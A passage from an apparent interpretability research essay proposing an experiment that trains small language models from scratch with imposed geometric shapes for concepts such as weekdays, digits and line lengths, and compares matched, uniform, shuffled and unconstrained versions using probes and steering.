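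### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to impose several kinds of learned shape on one language model and compare that model with a matched control. Todd and colleagues used only circles for the months, and Zeng and Wang used only a box. Both experiments started from trained models, which already had some version of the shapes.

A decisive experiment would train small language models from scratch on the same text. The text would include dates, numbers, wrapped lines and a planted variable with three hidden states, like the one that Jerpelea hid in artificial documents. Each concept would have the same reserved coordinates in every version that uses templates:

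| Version | What training imposes |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing |
| Matched | Circles for weekdays and digits, a rippled curve for character counts, a triangle for the hidden states |
| Uniform | A circle for every concept |
| Shuffled | The matched shapes, with the values in random order |
| Whole-space | A sphere for every activation, with no templates |

Each version would need several random seeds and its own tuning, because output scale and learning rate strongly affected the results in small spherical networks. Researchers would measure loss on general text and accuracy on tasks that use each concept. They would also steer the reserved coordinates to see whether the model uses them, and fit probes to the remaining coordinates to look for copies. Prompts that redefine the week would test whether the templates stop a model from following its context. Repeating the experiment with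 four, twenty and eighty templates would show whether they start to interfere.

The uniform version is the main test, because the conflict argument predicts where it should fail. A full circle puts a count of 150 next to a count of 1, so the model should confuse nearly full lines with empty ones. A circle also cannot represent partial belief in a hidden state, so predictions should suffer when the evidence is mixed. Weekdays should be unaffected. If the uniform version did as well as the matched one on every task, the interpretation would depend on the probes. Finding no second copy would mean that the choice of shape matters little. Finding a rippled curve for character counts outside the reserved coordinates would mean that the model had worked around its template, and reading only the reserved coordinates would miss the representation it uses.
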